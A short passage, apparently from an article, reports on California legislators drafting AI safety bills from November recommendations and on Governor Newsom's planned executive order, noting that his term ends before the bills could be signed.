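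California is trying to prepare in this way. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* reports that four legislators have drafted bills based on the November recommendations, and that Newsom wants agencies to start work before the bills pass. But Newsom's term ends in early January, so the next governor will decide whether to sign the bills.
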